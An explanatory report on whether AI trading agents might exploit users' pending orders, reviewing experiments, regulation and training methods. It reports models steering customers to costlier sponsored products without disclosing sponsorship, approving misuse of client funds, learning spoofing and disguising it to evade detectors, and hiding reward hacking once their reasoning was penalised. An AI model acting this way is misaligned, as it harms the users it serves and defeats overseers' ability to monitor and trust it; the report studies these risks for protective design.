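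Neither fleet showed an ability to predict prices. In the first, 16.2 per cent of vaults made a profit, and the median vault kept about half its value. But large numbers of agents sometimes made the same trade at about the same time. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within an hour. The agents did not communicate, but they read the same market data, and each purchase raised the trading volume that later agents saw. Anyone who could see their decisions before the trades went through could have bought first.

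The agents did not always agree. About 93 per cent of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying a token and others were selling it. Individual choices can also be hard to predict. When the researchers gave models the same recorded situation three times and required a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35 per cent of cases and two Qwen models did so in roughly 90 to 95 per cent. Someone with a copy of the model might therefore find it easier to predict what a crowd of agents will do than what a single agent will do, though the study did not test this.

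An operator can also influence demand directly. In the second fleet, the agents saw a short list of assets that included the three biggest risers. Assets on the list accounted for 46.5 per cent of new positions, compared with 8.9 per cent if the agents had chosen at random from all available assets. They chose the third-biggest riser 1.75 times as often as would be expected without the list's cut-off just below it. An operator could buy an asset, add it to the list, and sell after the agents had bought. The operator's purchase would come before any user's order existed, so a search for trades ahead of pending orders could miss it. The study reports no sign that DX Research Group did this.

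For each decision in the first fleet, the laboratory's unusually full records connect the user's instructions and settings to the prompt, the model's reasoning, the order, the safety checks and the result. The software let the operator's account exchange tokens but not withdraw them. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, explains that users' settings and strategies were also publicly readable on the blockchain. This public access reduced the operator's information advantage but let outsiders read the users' plans, the dilemma that Fábrega and colleagues describe.

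These records are limited evidence of loyalty because they cover only the agents' trades, and a disloyal operator could trade through an unrelated account. An agent's stated reasons can also be wrong or out of date. One agent in the second fleet opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. The raw records of that fleet are not public because they identify users.

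As of December 2026, no one has publicly documented a deployed AI agent front-running its own users. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because Barton and colleagues did not test for it and the companies best placed to detect it hold the records themselves.

### What regulators have said

The SEC came closest to a direct rule in July 2023, when it proposed regulating conflicts of interest in predictive data analytics. Brokers and investment advisers would have had to eliminate or neutralise any conflict that led their technology to put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. The proposal covered almost any algorithm or model that guides investment behaviour, and critics objected that this could include simple tools such as spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, along with its plan for retail order auctions.

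The rule would probably have covered an agent inside Robinhood's app. It would not have covered the developer of an outside agent unless the developer was a broker or adviser. Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would regulate such developers, but it would prohibit only conduct that harms users.

In July 2026, LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* reported that the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates US derivatives markets, were developing frameworks for governing AI. FINRA had already said in its 2026 oversight report that autonomous agents need new forms of supervision, according to Wealth Professional's *AI agents can now trade your stocks*. Its concerns included agents that act without human approval and agents that misuse sensitive data. FINRA wrote the report for brokerage firms, which can supervise the agents they deploy. It is less clear how a broker should supervise an agent that the customer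 chose and another company runs.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan new rules specifically for AI and would rely on its existing ones. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A firm that secretly traded ahead of its customers would struggle to show that it had done so. The duty binds only firms within the authority's remit, so it would apply to an outside AI provider only if the provider was carrying on a regulated activity, such as arranging investment deals. In January 2026 the authority began a review of AI's long-term effects on retail finance, including the use of agents that act for consumers.

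## Experiments on whether AI models put other interests before the user's

There is no public record of a deployed agent front-running its users, so the best evidence of how one might behave comes from experiments. Only one known experiment gave an AI system the opportunity that a disloyal broker has. Most of the others gave a language model a reason to favour a sponsor, an employer or a manager over the person or company it was advising.

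### Trading programs that learn from profit

Dasgupta's *Examining Misbehavior of Artificial Intelligence Traders in Simulated Financial Markets* simulated a brokerage that handled clients' orders and also traded for itself. Dasgupta was a student at Bowdoin College working with Professor David Byrd, who had already shown that a trading program rewarded only for profit can learn spoofing (placing orders to mislead other traders). The brokerage's own trader used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a higher reward. Only one of the trader's two versions could see client orders that the brokerage had not yet carried out. If that version had learned to front-run (trade ahead of those orders), it should have made more money than the other.

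In the first experiment, clients placed orders at random and the trader usually lost money. Dasgupta attributed the losses to this randomness. That explanation seems incomplete, because a front-runner can profit from knowing a client's next order even if the client chose it at random. The orders may have been too small to move the price much, or the trader may not have learned how to use the list.

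In the second experiment, clients traded on their own estimates of what the share was worth. The trader did much better, but its results with and without the list were indistinguishable. Dasgupta then examined the trades from one simulated day. In several cases, the trader that could see the list placed an order before the brokerage sent the exchange a client's order in the same direction. Dasgupta acknowledged that this could be a coincidence.

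Such coincidences would be common. If clients buy as often as they sell and the trader ignores them, about half of its orders will still match the direction of the next client order. Matches would be evidence of front-running only if the trader with the list had more of them than the trader without it, and Dasgupta's short summary does not compare the two. It also omits the size of the client orders and what the trader gained by going first. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether an AI broker would learn to front-run.

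Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025), in *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, used reinforcement learning to train a market-making program with more direct knowledge of a large order. In their simulated market, another program was buying or selling about one share a second, or roughly 5 per cent of the market's volume. An outside trader would normally have to infer such an order from public data. The market maker received a signal indicating whether the order was present and whether it was a purchase or a sale, so its knowledge was more like a broker's.

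The market maker learned to profit from large purchases but not from large sales. The researchers measured its performance by the Sharpe ratio, which compares profit with how much it varies. The ratio rose from about 40 before a large purchase to 150 during it, but fell from 38 before a large sale to −5 during it. The market maker had learned to hold extra shares whenever a large order was present, which helps only if the price is rising.

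The market maker did not seem to hurt the buyer, which paid an average of 0.24 basis points more than the starting price, compared with 7.05 when it traded without the market maker. Jafree and colleagues suggest that the market maker steadied prices instead of front-running. But the comparison combines two changes. Adding a market maker gives the buyer someone else to trade with, and telling the market maker about the order gives it a chance to exploit the buyer. The researchers did not test a market maker without this information in the same market, so the buyer might have paid even less with one.

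The design also limited front-running. The market maker could only post or cancel orders at the best current prices, so it could not rush to buy from sellers before the large buyer did. The results come from an early version of the program, which the researchers chose because further training made it respond to purchases and sales the same way.

### Sponsored flights

Language models might behave differently from these programs, because developers train them to help users and not just to maximise profit. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, as assistants on a flight-booking website. The website's instructions were to favour certain sponsoring airlines. A customer then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to recommend one of two.

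The sponsored flight cost between $1,200 and $1,500, and the other between $500 and $699. The researchers describe the sponsored flight as nearly twice as expensive, but with these ranges it could cost 1.7 to 3 times as much. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28 per cent. The sponsored flight typically cost $1,350 and the cheaper one $600, so a customer who followed this advice would pay $750 more. At a commission of 10 per cent, one of the rates the researchers later tested, the website would earn $135. The customer would lose more than five times what the website gained, whereas in the share example the two amounts were equal.

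The models recommended the sponsored flight 64 per cent of the time to customers who seemed well-off, such as neurosurgeons, and 49 per cent of the time to those who seemed poorer, such as warehouse workers. An agent connected to a brokerage account could look up the user's balance instead of guessing their wealth. Some models also recommended the sponsored flight to customers who had only enough money for the cheaper one. On average, the models did this in 21 per cent of trials.

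In a second test, closer to a pending request, the customer had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked the model to book it. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored flight every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81 to 94 per cent of trials, depending on the customer and the reasoning setting. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but when Grok mentioned the sponsored flight, it described it more favourably about 95 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did this. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the tone of the descriptions.

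The bookings were simulated, and price was the only important difference between the flights. Real customers may also care about departure times or airlines. The developers of the leading models have since released newer ones.

### Were the models just following instructions?

A website is entitled to promote its partners, and a model that does so at the website's request could be considered obedient rather than disloyal. Wu and colleagues reply that their prompts encouraged the models to recommend sponsors without requiring it, and that some models usually declined. But one prompt told the model to try to "guide customers towards purchasing" sponsored flights, which a new employee would probably take as an instruction.

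The researchers' own analysis of commissions also supports the objection. They told the models that the website would earn 1, 10 or 20 per cent of the price of a sponsored ticket, and varied the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000. They then calculated how each model's choices depended on the sum

*α* + *β* × (*n* − *s*)/*w* + *γ* × *r* × *s*

where *s* is the price of the sponsored flight, *n* is the price of the other flight, *w* is the customer's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. The higher the sum, the more likely the model is to recommend the sponsored flight. *α* represents the model's general tendency to favour the sponsor, *β* its response to the customer's extra cost as a share of their wealth, and *γ* its response to the website's commission. The researchers rescaled the last two terms so that *β* and *γ* could be compared.

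With reasoning turned on, *β* was 0.81 and *γ* was 0.35 for GPT-5.1, compared with 2.57 and 0.01 for Gemini 3 Pro. Most models responded more to the customer's cost than to the commission, and for many *γ* was close to zero. A model trying to make money for the website should promote sponsors more when the commission is higher. The weak response to commission suggests that the models were mainly following the prompt, although a model that already recommends the sponsor almost every time has little room to respond.

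The main flight results are therefore better evidence of what models will do for an operator than of what they would do on their own. Three other results from the same study are harder to explain as obedience to the operator.

In one test, the researchers kept the instruction to favour sponsors but also told the models to act only in the customer's best interests. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases over 90 per cent of the time. The two instructions conflicted, and the researchers did not establish why the second one had this effect, but obedience can't explain it.

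Another test involved payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans. The prompt told the model to promote two of them only "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". Users said they could not afford their rent, a car repair or a brother's insulin, or that they had just gambled away their savings. Nine of the ten models tested suggested the lenders in more than 60 per cent of trials. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in at most 1 per cent. The other models suggested the lenders so often that they either misjudged users' interests or ignored the condition, although an expensive loan may sometimes be a person's best option.

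The ranking changed when the sponsors were study services and the user asked for help with a maths problem, so a model that protects users in one task may not do so in another. Every model tried to solve the problem, but Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the sponsors in 25 per cent of its answers and GPT-5.1 never mentioned them.

When the models brought up a sponsored flight after the customer had chosen a different one, they also failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5, which did well in several other tests, failed to disclose it at least 95 per cent of the time. The website's prompt contained no instruction to hide or disclose the sponsorship. An operator that needs users' informed consent could not safely leave the explanation to the model.

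Even where the objection succeeds, it excuses only the model, because the operator wrote the instruction and would receive the commission. A model that reliably obeys its operator does not protect users from an operator that asks it to misuse their orders.

### Bias without an instruction

In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) avoided the problem of instructions by never asking the models to favour anyone. They asked eight models how much a fictional company should spend on a research programme or a marketing campaign. The company's chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half of the 5,757 trials, the forecast was $9.84 million, so the bonus was safe. In the other half, it was $9.77 million, and cancelling the $75,000 research budget would secure the bonus.

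The prompt told each model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. It also told every model to be objective and to consider the company's long-term value. Some cuts might be sensible when income is below target, whoever the model reports to, so the researchers compared how strongly a shortfall affected the models' recommendations under each supervisor.

When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1 per cent of the research budget, compared with an extra 4.3 per cent for those that reported to the auditor. From this, the researchers estimate that working for the chief executive increased the recommended cut by 3.8 percentage points, or about $2,850. The difference is fairly small, and the probability of one at least this large arising by chance was 6.5 per cent. The evidence was somewhat stronger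 when the researchers combined the auditor and the board, which gave a difference of 4.2 points. They found no such response in a decision about equipment that could not affect the bonus.

A follow-up with four models gave clearer evidence. All four reported to the chief executive, and the researchers varied who would receive the bonus. The models' recommended cuts increased by 12.2 points when the bonus was for the chief executive and by 4.2 points when it was for another executive.

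So and Imas report that five of the eight models showed a significant effect when they worked for the chief executive, all except Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini. This count overstates the evidence for loyalty because it does not subtract the same models' response when they worked for the auditor. The researchers chose the models partly because pilot tests suggested they would behave differently from one another, and many were already old or small when the main tests were run in April 2026.

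A second experiment made the long-term cost of cutting research explicit. The difference between working for the chief executive and working for the auditor was larger, at 7.8 points. But the researchers had excluded DeepSeek R1 after seeing that its results were strongly in the opposite direction. Including it reduced the difference to 4.2 points.

These experiments concern advice about a budget, not the handling of orders. If the effect carries over, seeing a document that shows the firm wants to sell 5,000 shares might be enough to make a brokerage's agent slightly more inclined to recommend those shares to users, even if nobody at the firm told it to put the firm's interests first.

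### Using customers' money

An older experiment, *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024), was based on FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after misusing customers' money. Twelve models played the chief executive of a firm that held customers' money, and the prompt stated that the firm could use it only to carry out customers' orders. The firm's trading division then asked for some of this money because it could not repay a loan due the next day.

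The researchers ran the basic scenario 500 times with each model. OpenAI's o1-preview approved the misuse in 10 per cent of runs, GPT-4 Turbo in 41 per cent and GPT-4o in nearly all. Nine of the twelve models approved it in at least 75 per cent of runs. Many models treated the misuse as a financial risk to weigh against the gains, and only o1-preview correctly applied fiduciary duty. Misuse was less common when the prompt described the industry as regulated.

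These models are now obsolete, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the test with current ones. The closest newer evidence is *I must delete the evidence* (2026), which tested 16 models instructed to protect a company's profits. Twelve followed criminal instructions at least half the time, including instructions to help cover up fraud and violence. The other four, GPT-5.2, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, resisted.

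That experiment does not reliably show what the four models would do with customers' money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had approved misusing such money in 76 per cent of Biancotti and colleagues' runs. A model may refuse to hide a violent crime but fail to recognise a breach of trust that looks like an ordinary business decision, as trading ahead of a user's order easily could.

### Would disclosure protect users?

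US rules on payment for order flow and FINRA's negative consent letters both rely heavily on disclosure. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether disclosure helps people resist a chatbot's sales pitch. They recruited 2,012 US residents who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored.

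Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. The last column shows the average share of their answers that were correct, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
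| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Participants chose sponsored books about as often with a chatbot as with a search page. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, participants who used it were almost three times as likely to choose a sponsored book as those who used the search page.

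The warning and labels reduced the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, so it could have missed a smaller effect. The comparison is also less exact because they tested the labels in a separate round a few weeks later. Even if the whole reduction was real, more than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book after a clear warning.

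One probable reason is that the labels identified the sponsored books without revealing how the chatbot was promoting them. In the version without labels, it wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others. It was also much more likely to add doubts and caveats when describing the other books, and this tactic was the one most strongly associated with participants choosing a sponsored book. The labels did not make the chatbot's descriptions more balanced, and it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

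It is less clear that participants ended up with worse books. The researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, so these books were probably as good as the rest and cost about the same. When offered a dollar instead of their book, 30 to 39 per cent of participants kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After participants learned the purpose of the study, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points among those whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, but by only 1 point among those who had used the search page. Someone persuaded to buy a $1,350 flight instead of a $600 one would have more reason to complain.

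The instruction-following objection applies fully to this experiment, because the researchers told the chatbots to persuade. The experiment therefore measures how well models can influence people, not whether they are inclined to. The five models did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. Claude Opus 4.5, which had often declined to recommend expensive flights, may have been more willing to promote books because doing so did not obviously harm anyone.

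These results cast doubt on treating a short notice as informed consent when an AI agent handles orders. A "Sponsored" label does not disclose that the agent will try to make the alternatives look worse. Salvi and colleagues suggest keeping product recommendations separate from commercial goals, or restricting the persuasive techniques that shopping agents may use.

Disclosure might work better if users could switch to another service. Participants who saw the warning had no neutral chatbot to switch to, whereas a user who learns that an agent's operator trades on pending orders could take the order elsewhere. But a user who stays would find a warning about front-running even harder to act on than a label on a book, because a shopper can at least read the chatbot's descriptions sceptically, while the user of a trading agent may see only the final price.

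So and Imas tested a different kind of disclosure, directed at the model. Telling models to identify any conflicts of interest before giving advice reduced their response to the chief executive's bonus by about a quarter, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Telling them that the bonus was a conflict and must not influence their advice reduced the response by 81 per cent, from 9.7 points to 1.9. Some of these tests were run months apart, so changes to the models could explain part of the difference. An operator could give its agent a similarly specific instruction about users' orders, but only one that wanted to protect its users would.

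### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given a language model both users' pending orders and a way to profit from them. *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (2026), by its own account the first study of language models carrying out large orders, examines how well they trade. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 a large purchase to carry out and recorded no misconduct alerts, but neither model had a second account through which it could have profited from the order. *FinSafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for financial uses of AI, has a category for harming customers' interests. The category's definition includes breach of confidentiality but does not mention trading ahead of customers' orders.

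One experiment still missing would give a model a user's order to buy 50,000 shares and control of a separate account that trades for the operator. In identical simulated markets, researchers would vary whether the model could see the order before trading for the operator, and whether its instructions encouraged profit, prohibited using the order for the operator's trades, or mentioned neither. It would be direct evidence of front-running if the operator's account bought the same shares more often, or made more money, when the model could see the order.

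## Training an agent not to use its users' orders

To keep a model from misusing users' orders, a developer has to state the behaviour it wants and then train the model to behave that way. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish general standards for their models. These standards matter for trading because customers can connect Claude and ChatGPT to Robinhood.

### What the developers' standards say

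Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) names three kinds of principal that Claude should act for: Anthropic, operators and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, although users have some entitlements that operators cannot override. It should treat an operator like a fairly trusted employer and follow an odd instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. For example, an airline might tell Claude not to discuss the weather, so that customers don't take Claude's remarks as a forecast of delays. Claude should refuse instructions that are illegal or would cause serious harm, and give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm increases.

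An operator that openly told Claude to cheat its customers would fail this test. But a realistic instruction might be to buy 5,000 shares for the firm's account before starting any customer order for 50,000. That could be a legitimate hedge. If it isn't, the customer loses about $500 on a $1 million purchase, which Claude might not consider serious harm, and the trade's legality may depend on whether the operator is a registered broker.

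The constitution gives less guidance on conflicts between users. It assigns roles according to who is taking part in a conversation. When Ben asks for advice, Ana is not taking part, so she is arguably not one of Claude's principals at that moment. Claude should still consider the interests of people who are not its principals, but a human agent would owe Ana a stricter duty to keep her order confidential.

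OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should follow instructions and resolve conflicts. The spec ranks an operator's instructions above a user's, within limits OpenAI sets. This ranking doesn't determine whether the agent may use Ana's order, because she has probably given no instruction about who else may use it, so the operator's instruction would not contradict anything she had asked for.

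Both standards are general, so a model has to work out how they apply to pending orders. A more specific rule could help, since So and Imas reduced models' bias far more by naming the conflict and telling them not to let it influence them than by telling them to look for conflicts. Anthropic already gives Claude supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity, and could add one on pending orders. But training may not make a model follow it reliably. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the document.

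### A draft rule

A rule for pending requests could read as follows:

> Use what you know about a user's pending request only to carry out that request. Do not use it to benefit anyone else by making, timing or recommending a trade or by passing on information, even if the user would lose nothing. The user may allow another specific use after learning who would gain and what the user could lose. These limits last until the information is public or out of date.

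The words "because of it" mean that an agent complies if it would have made the same trade, at the same time and in the same amount, without knowing about the request. The rule applies even when the profit doesn't harm the user, as in *Boardman v Phipps*, so the agent doesn't have to estimate whether a trade would cost the user anything. It also applies to plans as well as orders, so it would cover the 3,500 shares that Ana intended to sell herself.

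Suppose Ana has asked the agent to buy 50,000 shares at about $20.00, and the operator tells it to buy 5,000 for the firm first. The agent should refuse. If the firm buys 5,000 of these shares every Monday, the agent can make that purchase as usual, but it can't use Ana's order as a reason to move the purchase from the afternoon to the morning.

However, if the brokerage has agreed to sell Ana the shares at the closing price and owns none, the agent may buy them during the afternoon as a hedge, because this is part of carrying out her request. It may buy up to 50,000, no faster than it needs to. If it buys 55,000, the extra 5,000 are a bet on the price rise that her order will cause. FINRA's Rule 5270 would also require Ana's consent to the hedging, so the agent should check that the firm has it. A purchase made before the brokerage has agreed to the sale would count as another use under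 the draft rule and would need her specific consent.

Ben then asks whether to buy the same shares before or after lunch. The agent must not use Ana's order to answer, but refusing to discuss the shares could also suggest that a large order is pending. Suppose large orders are pending on 1 per cent of days, and the agent always refuses on those days but on only 2 per cent of others. A refusal would then raise the probability of a large order from 1 per cent to about 34 per cent. The agent should give Ben the answer it would have given without knowing about Ana's order. This is difficult unless her order is kept out of the agent's memory.

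The operator might also ask how many users plan to buy each share this week. The draft rule forbids the agent to answer, because counting the requests uses them for something other than carrying them out. This is right if the count would go to the firm's traders, but too strict if the operator needs the count to make sure it has enough cash to settle the trades. The rule therefore needs an exception for settling trades, keeping accounts secure and complying with the law, provided the results don't reach anyone who could trade on them.

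Finally, suppose the operator offers Ana a $300 rebate if she lets it buy 5,000 shares first. Letting it do so would cost her about $500, so she would still be $200 worse off after the rebate. In the simple model the operator's gain equals her loss, so no rebate could benefit both of them, and if Ana accepts, she has probably misunderstood the offer. A rebate makes more sense if the operator trades after her order, because the operator's profit then costs her nothing.

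The rule permits either arrangement with informed consent, but the agent should not persuade her to consent, because chatbots in Salvi and colleagues' experiment were so persuasive, even with a warning. The operator could ask for consent in a fixed notice outside the conversation, and the agent could act only on the recorded answer.

### How the reward creates the behaviour

If the developer scores an agent on the operator's profit during reinforcement learning, the agent can learn to trade ahead even though nobody intended it. In the share example, trading ahead adds $500 to that profit. This amount is *kaQ*, where *k* is the price impact of each share, *a* is the number of shares the agent buys and *Q* is the number the user buys. If the developer instead scores the agent on the user's execution quality, measured in dollars, the same trade lowers the score by $500.

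A developer might combine the two, giving weight *w* to the operator's profit and 1 − *w* to the user's costs. Trading ahead then changes the score by

*w* × *kaQ* − (1 − *w*) × *kaQ* = (2*w* − 1) × *kaQ*

so the agent gains from it whenever *w* is more than one half. Other kinds of misuse have different thresholds. In the *Boardman* section, an operator that sold shares just after the user's last purchase made $300 without costing her anything, so any weight on profit rewards that trade. Buying her shares too quickly raised the operator's profit by another $500 but cost her $2,500, so rushing pays only if *w* is above five-sixths.

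Scoring execution quality works only if the developer measures it from the right starting price. Suppose the agent buys 5,000 shares for the firm, which raises the price to $20.01, and then starts Ana's order. She pays an average of $20.06, or 5 cents above the price when her order began. An honest agent would have started at $20.00 and also paid 5 cents more, so the two would get the same score. The developer should measure from the price at the moment the agent first learned of Ana's plan. If that was the previous evening, unrelated news may also have moved the price, but such movements should roughly cancel out over many orders.

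User ratings are a worse basis for the score. If Ben buys 5,000 shares just before Ana's purchase instead of just after it, he saves about $500 and she pays about $500 more. Ben may rate the advice highly, while Ana is unlikely to notice her loss. Even a score that added up both users' actual costs would not discourage the agent from giving that advice, because Ben's gain cancels Ana's loss, so the developer has to penalise the use of Ana's order separately.

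Some operators adapt models for their own purposes and may prefer to reward them for profit. Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* that the owners of machine-learning systems usually have no incentive to adopt restrictions that protect users.

### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose an agent trained to maximise the operator's profit can make $550 by trading ahead, the rough figure from the share example, and has a 2 per cent chance of detection. If the penalty for detection is *P*, the average penalty is 0.02 × *P*. This exceeds the gain only if *P* is more than $550 ÷ 0.02 = $27,500, or 50 times the gain. The penalty must also grow with the trade, because an agent that buys twice as many shares makes about twice as much.

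Real penalties are often much smaller relative to the gain. The broker who tipped two customers about block trades paid about 1.06 times the gain. If we ignore the suspension, the lost job and the interest, a payment of that size would deter only someone who expected at least a 94 per cent chance of being caught.

A rare but large penalty is also a poor way to train an agent. A person can take a fine into account without having paid one, but a simple reinforcement-learning program learns only from the rewards it receives. With a 2 per cent detection rate, it has a 36 per cent chance of trading ahead 50 times without being caught, and each time it learns that the trade was profitable. The agent may also learn to stop hedging, because a $27,500 penalty costs it an average of $55 per hedge if the detector wrongly flags one in 500 legitimate hedges.

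Developers can avoid much of this problem by training in a simulated market, where they decide which orders exist and which the agent can see. If this lets them detect 95 per cent of misuse, a penalty of about $580 is enough to offset a $550 gain.

### Training with a detector

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) built a detector of market manipulation into a trading program's training. The program was much simpler than a language model, and the misconduct was spoofing, not front-running. A spoofer might buy shares and then place more buy orders that it doesn't want filled. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their prices. The spoofer then sells its shares and cancels the false orders.

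Each of these actions can be legitimate by itself, so Byrd trained the detector to examine sequences of 20. The training data came from about 2.6 million sequences in a simulated market, 3.2 per cent of them produced by a program written to spoof. The detector used only whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. On sequences not included in its training data, it missed one case of spoofing and wrongly flagged 36 legitimate sequences.

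The detector gave each sequence a score, *Θ*, from 0 to 1. Byrd used the score in two ways. In reward shaping, the profit *r* from selling shares became

*r*′ = *r* × (1 − *Θ*)

so a $1,000 profit counted as only $100 if the detector's score was 0.9. In action reranking, the program checked how each possible next action would affect the score before it acted, and became less likely to choose those with high scores.

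| Trading program | Average daily profit | Average detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Unable to cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 |
| Rewarded for profit, with no detector | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 |
| Action reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 |
| Written to spoof | $48,627 | 0.842 |

The program rewarded only for profit learned to spoof without being told to. Both uses of the detector greatly reduced the score, and the programs still earned about 50 times as much as the one that could not cancel orders. Byrd concluded that they had learned to make good profits without spoofing.

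The programs might also have found forms of manipulation that the detector missed. The experiment can't rule this out, because Byrd equated spoofing with a high score from the detector. The other traders' results give some reason to suspect it. When the detector guided the program, the same groups of traders gained and lost as when a program was written to spoof, though most of the gains and losses were about half as large. Byrd acknowledged that this kind of training can discourage only what the detector recognises and recommended using several detectors together.

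An agent can learn to get past a detector while continuing the conduct the detector is meant to prevent. Byrd cites Wang and Wellman (2020), who trained a spoofing program that learned to avoid detection by disguising its orders as market making.

Several agents can also hide spoofing that would be detected in a single agent. Warlick (2024), in *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders*, repeated Byrd's work with a more advanced program, which also learned to spoof but often made money without doing so. A newer detector was 99.9 per cent accurate. But when several programs shared their planned trades, the detector had to examine combinations of accounts rather than single accounts, and 20 accounts have more than a million combinations. Warlick suggested narrowing the search to those with enough money to spoof the market.

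Front-running is harder to recognise from orders alone. A purchase made just before Ana's looks the same whether or not the agent had information about her upcoming order. A detector would also need a record of what information the agent received and when.

### Penalising what the agent writes

A developer might look for this evidence in the reasoning that many language models write before they act. If an agent wrote that it should buy before Ana did, the developer could detect the misuse immediately. But penalising the agent for writing this might teach it to hide its reasons.

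Google saw this effect when it mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language about reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of it in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

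If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of hacks the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small, did not involve trading, and did not produce a model for public release.

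*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as a reason why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A developer training a trading agent could likewise penalise only its trades, messages and advice. The agent would then have less incentive to hide its intentions in its reasoning, so the reasoning would remain useful for checking its conduct.

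### Matched pairs

To penalise an agent for using an order, a developer needs to know what the agent would have done without seeing it. The developer could create pairs of training examples in which the market, the instructions and the accounts are identical, but the agent can see Ana's order in only one. Whether the agent should behave the same way in both depends on the situation.

| Situation | Ana's order hidden | Ana's order visible |
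|---|---|---|
| The agent invests $100,000 for the firm | Chooses from public data | Makes the same choices |
| Ben asks when to buy the shares | Gives ordinary advice | Gives the same advice |
| Ben has scheduled a purchase for 11 a.m. | Buys at 11 a.m. | Buys at 11 a.m. |
| The firm has agreed to sell Ana 50,000 shares at the closing price, and she has consented to hedging | Has no reason to hedge | Gradually buys up to 50,000 |

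The last situation is essential because an agent trained only on pairs that should match might learn never to trade while a customer's order is pending. That would protect Ana from front-running but could raise the price she pays, as waiting until the final minute did in the example of the £100 million currency order. Refusing to make Ben's scheduled purchase would also harm him, and might alert him to Ana's order.

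Barton and colleagues found that a language model can make different choices in identical situations, so a single pair is weak evidence. The developer would therefore have to run each side of a pair many times and penalise differences in how often the agent buys, how much it buys and when. The developer should also include pairs in which Ana's order is for an unrelated share, to check whether the agent reacts to her information or just to seeing any customer's order.

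The training examples should cover more than shares, because the tests by Wu and colleagues suggest that a model that protects users in one task may not do so in another. An agent trained not to front-run share purchases might still front-run purchases of domain names or hotel rooms.

### Withholding the order

A developer or operator can also build the system so that the component that trades for the firm never receives users' orders. One component talks to Ana and carries out her order. Another manages the firm's account using only public data and the firm's instructions. They share no memory, records or search tools, like two desks separated by an information barrier under Rule 5270. The firm's component might still detect from public trades that someone is buying, as any other trader might.

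Byrd's experiment illustrates the advantage of this approach. The program that could not cancel orders scored practically zero on the detector, although it was trained without a detector or penalty. Similarly, a component that never receives Ana's order can't misuse it, however strongly its reward favours profit. An operator can also check who has access to an order more easily than what a model has learned.

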